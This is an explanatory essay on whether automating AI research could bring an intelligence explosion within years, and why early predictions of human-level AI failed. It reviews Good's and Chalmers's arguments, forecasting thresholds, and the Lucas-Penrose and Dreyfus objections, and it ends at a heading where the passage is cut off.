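# Could an intelligence explosion come within a few years, and why were AGI and superintelligence once judged out of reach?

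## What an intelligence explosion is and which thresholds matter

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give a rough sense of the speed, with advances that would otherwise take years taking months or less. The idea is about sixty years old, but it has become a practical concern because AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them.

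The question is whether AI could soon do AI research well enough that progress speeds itself up. The leading companies employ thousands of people who think of ways to improve a model, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next. If AI systems did all of this work well, each improved system would be a better researcher than the last and would immediately start developing the next one. Semafor reported in *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) that 23 of 25 AI experts surveyed in 2025 thought automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. At a July 2025 workshop that Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) describe in *When AI Builds AI*, people from AI companies, government and universities broadly agreed that an explosion was possible, but reached no consensus on whether progress was more likely to accelerate or to level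 off.

### Good's argument and the premise it leaves out

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, made the argument in a single paragraph of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), a paper that later writers usually date to 1965. It begins with a definition. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. An ultraintelligent machine is therefore better at designing machines than people are, and can design a better one than people can. Since people designed the ultraintelligent machine itself, a machine beyond anything people can design is also beyond it. The successor is ultraintelligent too, so the same reasoning applies to the successor, and so on up. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably"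 be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". (Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the year 2000.)

Given the definition, most of this is hard to fault. A machine that beats people at every intellectual activity also beats them at designing machines. But "unquestionably" is too strong, because Good's steps establish that each machine can build a better one without establishing how much better. The philosopher David Chalmers gave an example in *The Singularity* (2010): a 10% gain in intelligence might yield only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. If the gains kept halving forever, intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above its starting level. If every generation instead gained 10%, intelligence would reach almost 14,000 times its starting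 level after a hundred generations. Each machine in both sequences is better than the one before, as Good requires, but only the second sequence is an explosion.

The missing premise is that the gains must not shrink too fast from one generation to the next. They can shrink a little without creating a ceiling. If each generation's gain is 10% divided by the generation's number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), growth has no limit, but doubling takes about 600 generations, which is too slow to count as an explosion either.

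In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named the missing quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment". This is how much thinking ability a system gains when it uses the ability it already has to improve itself. He illustrated it with *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a pile of uranium eventually gives rise to. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies away, and Yudkowsky called the corresponding case for AI a "fizzle". A value slightly above 1 corresponds to "combustion", steady growth like that of the world economy, and a value well above 1 corresponds to an intelligence explosion. Economists now ask the related question of whether *r*, the returns to research effort, is above 1.

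### Chalmers's version in steps

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that a critic could see exactly which step to deny. It uses three levels. "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

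1. Before long, AI will exist.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long.

Each step includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban. The time phrases are deliberately loose. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so someone can accept every step and still expect no intelligence explosion this century.

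Chalmers supports step 1 by arguing that the brain looks like a machine that engineers could in principle imitate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. Step 2 depends on how people reach human-level AI. If their method is easy to improve, improving it a little further gives AI+. Machine learning is such a method, because engineers can refine the learning procedure or run it for longer. Copying a human brain into a computer is not obviously one, because making the copy more exact would not make it cleverer than the original.

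Step 3 repeats Good's argument and adds the missing premise. This premise, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, is that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. It could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if returns diminish as in the 10%, 5%, 2.5% example, or if greater intelligence does not make a system a better designer. Chalmers thought this premise was the most promising one for opponents to challenge, and it remains so.

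Critics of Good's argument often object that there is no single thing called intelligence. Chalmers has a sound reply, which matters for the forecasts of 2026. The argument needs only one capacity, perhaps programming ability, where having more of it makes a system better at creating systems with still more. Other abilities would explode only to the extent that they increase along with that capacity, and whether they do is a separate question for each. For example, an explosion in the ability to do AI research could bring an explosion in mathematical ability but a much smaller one in the ability to run a hospital.

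### How AI models are made

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very long list of numbers that a computer adjusts during training. Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the computer runs enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, through the network and adjusts the numbers so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and a checker scores the attempts, for example by testing whether a program runs or an answer is right. The computer then adjusts the numbers to make approaches that succeeded more likely. A large training run can take three months or more.

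An AI model's ability depends on data, compute (the computing power used to train models, run them and test ideas) and algorithms (the recipes for training and running models). A better algorithm achieves the same ability with less compute. Researchers find better algorithms largely by trial and error, which also uses compute.

Toner and colleagues divide this research roughly into two roles. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas get compute. Research engineers write the code, monitor experiments, fix bugs and build the environments in which models practise. The coding that AI has taken over is mainly engineers' work.

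AI could speed up its own development through better chips or better software. A new chip design has to wait years for factories to be built, while a better model can be used in the research almost as soon as it exists. Most of the current discussion is therefore about a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which algorithms, data and code improve while the stock of chips stays the same. Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again.

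They also estimate how large that workforce could be. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by the tokens used per run gives 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten either way. This assumes that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's systems. The head count is also a poor guide to output, because all those researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments.

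### The thresholds that forecasts confuse

When people say that "it" will arrive in 2027 or 2040, they may mean any of several things. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has the most careful definitions, which appear in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) has newer wording for coding, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) has newer wording for research. The table paraphrases the group's definitions for every threshold except the last, which is given its ordinary meaning.

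| Threshold | Definition | What can still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coding ("Automated Coder") | The leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Judgement about which experiments to run |
| Full automation of AI research ("Superhuman AI Researcher", SAR) | A company would sooner have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI | Skill in other fields |
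| Artificial general intelligence, AGI ("Top-Expert-Dominating AI", TED-AI) | At virtually every cognitive task, AI is at least the equal of the top human experts | Physical work, and employers' willingness to use it |
| Superintelligence | At virtually every cognitive task, AI leads the best humans by twice the margin by which they lead a median professional | Factories, robots, legal permission |
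| Automation of all jobs | Machines do all paid work, including physical work | |

Automating research takes more than automating coding. It also requires what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, which is skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. A company with unlimited free programmers would still have limited compute and would still need someone to decide how to use it.

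The phrase "would sooner have" in the wording for coders and researchers compares AI alone with humans alone. A company could meet that test while a mixed team of humans and AI still outperformed both, so the last human researchers might have useful work for some time after SAR. Under the group's stricter 2025 wording, a SAR would make all human researchers obsolete.

AGI is the loosest term in the table. Chalmers's "AI" only has to match an average person, whereas the AI Futures Project now uses "AGI" in its charts for a system that equals the top experts in virtually every field. A system could meet Chalmers's definition years before it met theirs. Definitions of superintelligence vary just as much. One requires twice the lead that the best humans have over a median professional, which is surely far less than the gap between a person and a mouse that another requires.

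Automating all jobs is a different kind of threshold, because it depends on the world outside the laboratory. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) takes seriously the idea of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones still. But he argues that no milestone a company reaches in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030 but calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work.

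### When a threshold arrives, and how fast things move afterwards

Forecasting when AI will reach a threshold is separate from forecasting how fast it will progress afterward. Yudkowsky's example of a uranium pile shows why. In the pile that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times as large as the last (a *k* of 1.0006). The neutron count took two minutes to double because a small share of the neutrons came out late, from the breakdown of fission products. Had all of them come out at once, the same *k* would have doubled the count every tenth of a second, because less time would have passed between generations. Delays in AI research, such as a three-month training run, could likewise slow progress after a threshold.

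The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI research will be automated separately from how quickly superintelligence will follow. In December 2025, the group's Eli Lifland put the median date for an Automated Coder in mid-2032. He gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year and a 60% chance that it would follow within three, leaving 40% for a slower rise or none at all. In the group's simulations, going from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to superintelligence sometimes took only months, while in other runs the explosion fizzled out and further progress had to wait for more compute. A forecaster can consistently expect automated research very soon with a slow rise afterwards, or late automation followed by a very fast rise.

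A debate between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the researcher Ege Erdil shows how different thresholds can make a disagreement look larger than it is. According to Patel's (2026) summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo sees more than a 50% chance. The difference is real, but both regard it as not very large, and both think the situation calls for a serious plan. Their forecast dates are much further apart, but they refer to different thresholds. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Full automation, as most people use the phrase, includes physical jobs, and for 2027 Erdil expects robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed. Someone who shared all of Kokotajlo's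 beliefs about AI research could still expect the last human job to be automated in the 2040s.

The definition of AGI can shift the forecast date by much more than that. A 2023 survey of AI academics, which the AI Futures Project cites, gave a median date of 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

People also tend to leave out a forecast's conditions when they repeat it. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and its November forecast of a SAR in 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments or the companies halted the work next spring, 2027 could pass without a SAR and the forecast would not have been wrong.

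## Early dates for thinking machines and how they failed, 1950 to 2011

People have predicted dates for machine intelligence since the first electronic computers, and every predicted date for human-level AI up to 2011 passed without it. Sceptics have cited this record as a reason to discount later predictions. The strength of that reason depends on why the forecasters were wrong and on what they wrote, which is sometimes milder than the versions people repeat.

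### The first dates, 1950 to 1970

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers to play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. A machine could meet that standard by fooling three interrogators in ten, a far easier target than AGI.

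Turing gave a rough calculation along with the date. He guessed that the game needed about a billion binary digits of storage, half the capacity of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and expected engineers to supply it without much trouble. Writing the program was the hard part. At his own rate of a thousand digits a day, sixty programmers would need fifty years to write about a billion digits, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". As a quicker method, he suggested writing a simple program that could learn as a child does and then teaching it. He also admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature". By 2000 an ordinary home computer had far more storage than he had thought necessary, but nobody had written a program that could play the game to his standard.

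Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made bolder predictions in a 1957 talk, quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). They said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. They relied on a handful of early systems, including one that could find proofs of theorems, one that could tell two printed characters apart, and one that designed small electric motors for a manufacturer. Simon warned the audience that successful examples were "still very few". By the 1967 deadline, no computer had become chess champion or discovered an important new theorem. The chess prediction came true thirty years late, in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov.

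Simon's best-known forecast is that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date it to 1965, but Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. He also doubts that Simon meant anything like human-level AI, because Simon also said that people would keep a comparative advantage in some work, such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with customers face to face. But people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines are better at all of them, so this remark softens the forecast less than it seems to. Read literally, Simon predicted that machines would be able to do all human work by 1980, and no such machines existed by then.

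I. J. Good, whose argument for an intelligence explosion opened this subject, kept revising his date for a thinking machine. In statements that Muehlhauser collected, Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1970 he guessed 1994, give or take ten years, so his estimated wait had grown to twenty-four years. In his 1965 paper, Good favoured a date before 2000 and thought the machine would probably use a very large artificial neural network with many parts running at once, learn partly through positive and negative reinforcement, and have high linguistic ability. That is a fair description of the AI models of 2026, which arrived decades later than he predicted.

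Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines, and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". He pointed to programs that could already play games, learn to play them, handle abstract mathematical problems and deal with some ordinary language. A generation later, in the mid-1990s, computers were close to beating the world chess champion but could not reliably follow a children's story.

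Minsky probably never made the more extreme prediction attributed to him in a 1970 *Life* article by Brad Darrach, that a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" would exist in three to eight years and reach genius level a few months later. He denied the quotation as soon as he saw it in print, and Muehlhauser found many other reasons to distrust Darrach's reporting. Darrach called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described the Stanford robot Shakey, which could barely get along a straight corridor, as able to travel about the moon for months.

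### Why small successes did not grow

The optimists could point to real achievements. Michie (1973), an AI researcher at Edinburgh, described the best programs of the period in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*. Arthur Samuel's checkers program had learned to play as well as a good county player, and far better than Samuel himself. Another program solved school algebra problems posed in English. DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of organic molecules from laboratory measurements, outperformed post-doctoral chemists on certain classes of compound.

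Many of these programs depended on search. A game-playing program looks at each move it could make, then at each possible reply, and so on as far ahead as it can manage, and picks the move that leads to the best position. The possibilities multiply at every step, a problem researchers call the combinatorial explosion. With ten options at each step, there are 100,000 sequences of five steps but 100 billion billion sequences of twenty. A method that solved a five-step problem in a minute could therefore be hopeless on a twenty-step one. Better hardware would barely help, because a computer a million times faster can look only six steps further ahead.

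Knowledge can cut the search down. One compound in Michie's DENDRAL results had 11,428,365 possible structures. Chemical theory and one kind of measurement reduced these to 22,366, and a second kind of measurement left one. But people had to supply the chemistry. Michie's other example was the problem of whether 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard when two opposite corners are removed. A program that tries arrangements one after another soon has too many to check, and a larger board makes this worse. A person who notices that the missing squares are the same colour, and that every domino covers one white square and one black, sees immediately that it cannot be done. Getting a program to find and use such a fact for itself was an unsolved problem.

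Outside games and chemistry, it was also hard to set a limit on the knowledge a program would need. Michie borrowed an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration because "they feared violence", or because "they advocated revolution". Readers immediately understand that "they" means the councilmen in the first version and the women in the second, but only because they know a lot about councils and demonstrations. Machine translation failed because programs lacked this kind of knowledge. In 1966 an American advisory committee reported that no machine translation of general scientific text existed or was likely soon, and the US government cancelled its funding for translation projects.

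Physical tasks had the same difficulty. Michie pointed out that the computer guiding Apollo to the moon had an easier job than a robot sent to the tobacconist's. A few equations described the spacecraft's world, but the robot might find the stairs blocked or the front door locked. Even a toy world with two places and three actions was hard to describe in formal logic, because the program also needed rules stating everything that each action left unchanged.

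Simon and Minsky had assumed that later progress would resemble early progress. In 1982 a writer in *Fortune* called this the "first-step fallacy", the belief that success with a simple system is the first step to a practical, intelligent machine.

### Lighthill's report and the cautious majority

Brian Flowers headed the Science Research Council, the main funder of university research in Britain. He asked Sir James Lighthill, whom the AI pioneer John McCarthy described in a review, *Artificial Intelligence* (1973), as a distinguished hydrodynamicist, for a survey of AI. In his report, published in 1973, Lighthill said the field had fallen well short of its promises, and he attributed this largely to the combinatorial explosion. According to one of the histories Muehlhauser consulted, the British government then ended support for AI research in all but two universities.

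DARPA, the American military research agency, cut its AI funding at about the same time. Money for neural networks, the approach Good had correctly picked, had already dwindled after Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that simple versions had severe limits. Historians disagree about how bad this first "AI winter" was. Nils Nilsson, himself an AI researcher, called the decade from about 1975 a boom because governments and industry kept paying for useful applications.

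Simon and Minsky had never spoken for the whole field. Michie's article includes a 1972 poll in which 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence estimated when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. By Muehlhauser's count, 27% answered twenty years or less, 32% between twenty and fifty, and 42% more than fifty. The median answer was fifty years, or 2022, which was a better guess than any date from Simon, Minsky or Good.

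Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, noted that this median was further off than the 30 to 40 years typical of later surveys. She counted 63 respondents, compared with eleven other pre-1980 predictions in the collection she used, so the poll ought to carry more weight than the famous quotations. But the respondents seem to have had only about five options, so someone who expected human-level AI in 35 years may have rounded up to 50. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* adds that Michie's article gives almost no details of the method. The poll also came about 15 years after the 1956 Dartmouth conference that founded the field, so it cannot show what researchers believed in 1957.

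Some researchers were already sceptical in 1961. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a different type of computer from any then in existence. When Minsky offered bets that year on what computers would eventually do, John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Muehlhauser thought that if he had studied the question at the time for fewer than 15 hours, he might well have been persuaded by the optimists. After more than 40 hours, he thought he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce, especially once he could read the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 critique, which he judged largely correct about the methods of the day.

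Researchers could have ulterior motives for caution too. In June 1972, Michie and nine others met in Italy to discuss the threats that machine intelligence might pose to humanity. In *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a historian argues that their claims that it was too early to speculate about social effects were disingenuous and made partly because of threats to research funding.

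### Dates from the growth of computing power

Money and excitement returned in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules to one narrow task. The first commercially successful one configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving it an estimated $40 million a year. Muehlhauser concludes that this boom was mostly about such products and had little to do with human-level AI. A search for individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992 found only three, all made by projecting when growing computing power would match an estimate of the brain's.

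Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, used a similar method at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. Vinge (1993) wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that "within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence," and that the human era would end shortly after. He based the date largely on the "amazingly steady curve" of progress in computer hardware, and added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in March 2023 without a superhuman intelligence, but the wider range has not yet passed.

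The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, a date that has not yet arrived. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) quotes this as his "key (and consistent)" prediction. He based it mainly on Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which he treated as part of a much longer acceleration in biological evolution and technology.

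Armstrong and Sotala point out that comparing computers with the brain may show when computers will be powerful enough, but it gives a date for AI only if using that power requires no new ideas. Turing's forecast had failed for this reason. Computers had the storage he predicted on time, but nobody had written the program. Hardware forecasters have still done better than the people who extrapolated from early demonstrations. Kurzweil's 2029 falls within the range of dates that forecasters gave in 2026, while Simon's 1980 was decades too early.

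### Ninety-five predictions compared

To look beyond a few famous forecasters, Armstrong and Sotala used 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) had collected from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI or something close to it. Armstrong reduced each to a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if a forecaster gave probabilities, he took the year by which they put the chance at 50%. If a prediction was only for partial AI or for superintelligence, he used its date unadjusted.

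Predicted dates commonly differed by fifty years, but there was some clustering around twenty years after the prediction was made. Of the 62 predictions that the paper attributes to experts, 21 (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years in the future, as did 13 of the 33 it attributes to non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. This gives some support to the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. The predictions did not support another joke, that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

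The paper's most quoted finding, that experts could not be told apart from non-experts, was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the public data had no column recording who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for how each prediction was made, where one possible entry was "expert authority". As a result, Good, Kurzweil and several others appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016) acknowledged the error in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* and blamed a misunderstanding between him and Armstrong about what the data meant.

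Armstrong then grouped the predictions by who had made them. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. The data are sparse, but they suggest that people working on AGI expected it soonest and that other AI researchers were more cautious.

The 2012 paper's argument about feedback does not depend on the spreadsheet. Experts predict well when they get quick feedback, as weather forecasters do. Someone who predicts human-level AI in twenty years must wait twenty years for feedback and has never seen a comparable event. This is a good reason to distrust any confident date, early or late.

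### What can be inferred from the failures

Most of the experts reached by the Michie poll did not think AI was imminent. This undermines the premise that experts have been calling AI imminent since the 1950s and have always been wrong, which is used to argue that they are probably wrong now. The dates people remember come disproportionately from enthusiasts. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that selecting optimistic people moves the median prediction about two decades earlier, and that the tendency to publish short-term forecasts moves it earlier by less than another decade. Biases of this size are a reason to add years to an enthusiast's date, but hardly a reason to ignore it.

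Counting failures can also mislead. Suppose that someone had announced every year from 1957 onwards that AI would arrive within twenty years, and that it does arrive in 2030. By the end of 2011, 35 of the announcements would have failed and none would have come true, yet the one made in 2011 would be correct. Every forecast that falls due before AI arrives will fail, however near the arrival is. The count is also limited to people who gave early dates, because a forecast of 2100 cannot yet have failed.

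Each year without AI makes it less likely that AI is easy, but the failures alone cannot determine the chance that it will arrive soon, because that estimate depends mostly on a starting assumption they don't supply. Take someone in 2011 who knew only that AI had failed to arrive in each of the 55 years since the Dartmouth conference. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet, gives a 26% chance of AI in the following twenty years. But the rule assumes a 50% chance in the very first year, which is absurdly high. If the starting chance is 1 in 300, the same arithmetic gives about 5%.

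A more useful question is whether a new forecast repeats an old mistake. Simon and Minsky extrapolated from a few demonstrations without measuring how performance fell as problems grew, and a later forecaster who does the same deserves the same doubt. *AI prediction case study 2*, which looks back at Dreyfus's critique, says computer scientists in 1965 should have watched for a repeating cycle of success, excitement, difficulties and stalling. People can check for this cycle in any boom by looking at whether progress slows when systems are applied to problems they weren't built for.

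The early failures also made experts less willing to discuss human-level AI. Muehlhauser found that few of them spoke of it as a medium-term possibility after about 1973, partly because they had learned from the field's earlier overoptimism. At a 1984 panel that introduced the term "AI winter", senior researchers urged their colleagues to keep public expectations down. Some of the later reticence therefore came from the failed predictions of the 1960s, which makes it weaker evidence that AI was far away than a new assessment of the technology would have been.

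## Arguments that machines could never reach human-level or greater intelligence

A later forecast could be right even though the early ones failed. Some philosophers and scientists have argued that no predicted date can be right, because no machine could ever match a human mind. If one of their arguments worked, there would be little point in studying trends in AI. Other critics accept that machines could match people but deny that progress would then speed up.

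Turing answered nine objections in his 1950 paper. He called the argument from telepathy "quite a strong one" because he thought the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming. He suspected that many people doubted machines could think because the machines they had seen were ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for any other. Such flaws are a reason to doubt particular machines, but an argument that machines could never match human intelligence has to identify something that minds do and no machine could do, however well built.

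### Lovelace: machines originate nothing

In notes published in 1843, Ada Lovelace described the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. Later writers turned this into an argument against machine intelligence. They argued that a computer does only what its program specifies, and people write the program, so a computer can't produce anything that people did not put in. Human intelligence includes having new ideas, so on this view no computer could have it.

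Turing doubted that Lovelace had meant to go so far, since she was describing one engine on the evidence she had. His main reply was that the conclusion does not follow, because a person who knows a fact doesn't immediately know all its consequences. Someone can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon and still have no idea what the best move is. Machines often surprised Turing, usually because he had not worked out beforehand what they would do. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one.

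Turing pointed out that a program could learn, and that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it. Arthur Samuel, for example, programmed a computer to learn checkers, though he could not have told it how to play better than he did.

So both premises can be true and the conclusion false. A defender of Lovelace can still credit the programmer with whatever a machine comes up with, but who gets the credit doesn't affect whether a machine can design a better machine than any person could.

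Turing's discussion of Lovelace also includes an early version of the uranium-pile comparison that Yudkowsky later used for self-improving AI. Turing compared an idea entering a mind to a neutron entering an atomic pile. He thought that in most minds an idea produces on average less than one further idea, so the process dies out, but that in a few minds it produces a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made "supercritical" in this sense, and admitted that the comparison was not a convincing argument either way.

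### Lucas and Penrose: the argument from Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a fixed set of starting assumptions, called axioms, and rules for deriving further statements from them. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that for any consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic, one can construct a statement that amounts to "This statement cannot be proved in this system". If the system could prove the statement, the statement would be false. A consistent system therefore cannot prove it, which is what it asserts, so the statement is true.

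The Oxford philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, concluded that minds are not machines. His argument has three premises:

1. Any machine that works by definite rules corresponds to a formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and can do arithmetic, it cannot prove its own Gödel statement.
3. A human being can see that the Gödel statement is true.

For every machine, there is something a mind can do that the machine cannot, so no machine is a complete model of a mind.

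Adding the missing statement to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the enlarged machine has a new Gödel statement. Neither does programming the machine to keep adding such statements for ever, because Gödel's method also applies to the machine with that procedure included. Turing had already objected that a person can outdo only one machine at a time, and that another machine might answer correctly. Lucas thought this missed the point, because he was trying to show that minds and machines differ, and one difference is enough to show that.

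The problem is the third premise. Gödel proved that *if* the system is consistent, its Gödel statement is true. A machine can prove that conditional as well as a person can. To assert the statement itself, a person also has to know that the system is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If human beings are machines, the system is the one in their own heads, and they cannot prove its consistency either. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam raised the consistency problem with Lucas in conversation before the 1961 paper appeared.

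Lucas answered that people contradict themselves by mistake rather than as a policy. Someone who notices a contradiction gives up one half of it, whereas an inconsistent formal system can prove every statement. He also thought that people have to assume their own consistency to think at all. Perhaps they do, but they can assume it without knowing it, and a machine could work on the same unproved assumption. Mathematicians have also trusted reasoning that turned out to be wrong. Lucas himself mentions that intuitive set theory proved inconsistent, and Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

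Another philosopher, Paul Benacerraf, objected that constructing a Gödel statement for a system requires understanding that system in detail. A person might be a machine too complicated for any person to understand, in which case nobody could write the statement that was supposed to separate people from machines. C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas cannot say so without contradicting himself, so people seem to have the same sort of limitation as machines.

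The physicist Roger Penrose proposed a new version in 1994. Suppose a formal system, F, captures everything a certain mathematician can know to be true. She knows that her reasoning is sound (it never leads to anything false), so F must be sound. So must F′, which is F with the added assumption that she is F. She therefore knows that the Gödel statement of F′ is true, but F′ cannot prove it. This contradicts the original supposition, under which her reasoning is just that of F′, so Penrose concluded that no formal system could capture her reasoning.

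The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Chalmers thought the weakest step in Penrose's Gödel argument was the assumption that a mathematician knows she is sound, and tried to show that this assumption alone leads to a contradiction. If he is right, the contradiction gives no reason to deny that she is a machine. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, and that only the truths they regard as "unassailable" have to be sound. The computer scientist Drew McDermott found this far too vague. Penrose also inferred that consciousness arises from quantum processes in microtubules, tiny structures inside cells, but there is little reason to believe this without the Gödel argument.

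Lucas's Gödel argument fails as a proof, and it would set only a small limit on AI even if it worked. Lucas accepted that machines could outdo human minds in nearly all respects, and he called the question they could not answer "niggling". He even allowed that a sufficiently complicated construction might answer its own Gödel question correctly, though he would then call it a mind and not a machine. Which word is right hardly matters for the prospects of an intelligence explosion, because a system could become the world's best AI researcher without proving its own Gödel statement.

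### Dreyfus: skill that nobody can write down

Hubert Dreyfus expanded his 1965 critique of AI into a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that experts mostly do not follow rules, even unconsciously. An experienced driver or chess player recognises a familiar kind of situation and responds to it. Nobody can write out this know-how as a complete set of rules. Computers, he argued, can only follow rules that someone has written out, so they cannot acquire human skill.

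Turing had considered a simpler argument along these lines. Drivers can be told to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but those rules don't tell them what to do if a fault makes both appear together. He agreed that nobody could write rules for every eventuality, but he distinguished "rules of conduct", which people can consciously follow, from "laws of behaviour", which are laws of nature as they apply to a human body, such as that a man will squeak if you pinch him. Even if there are no complete rules of conduct, laws of behaviour may still govern what people do. A mechanism could therefore produce skilled behaviour without containing any rules that describe the skill.

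Trained neural networks are mechanisms of this kind. Engineers write the procedure that adjusts the network's numbers, but nobody writes rules for recognising a dog. In 2012 a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, classified pictures much better than earlier programs had. The computer followed exact rules of arithmetic, but those rules weren't about dogs, just as the chemistry of a nerve cell isn't. The premise that computers need written rules for a skill is false, so the argument fails.

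Dreyfus was still right about a great deal. Most AI researchers of his day tried to write out what their programs needed to know, and the programs broke down roughly where he expected. He later accepted that neural networks avoid the problem of written rules, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they had something like human bodies and needs. That doubt is a prediction about how well training will work, including for common sense, and experiments can test it.

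### A claimed proof that learning human cognition is too hard

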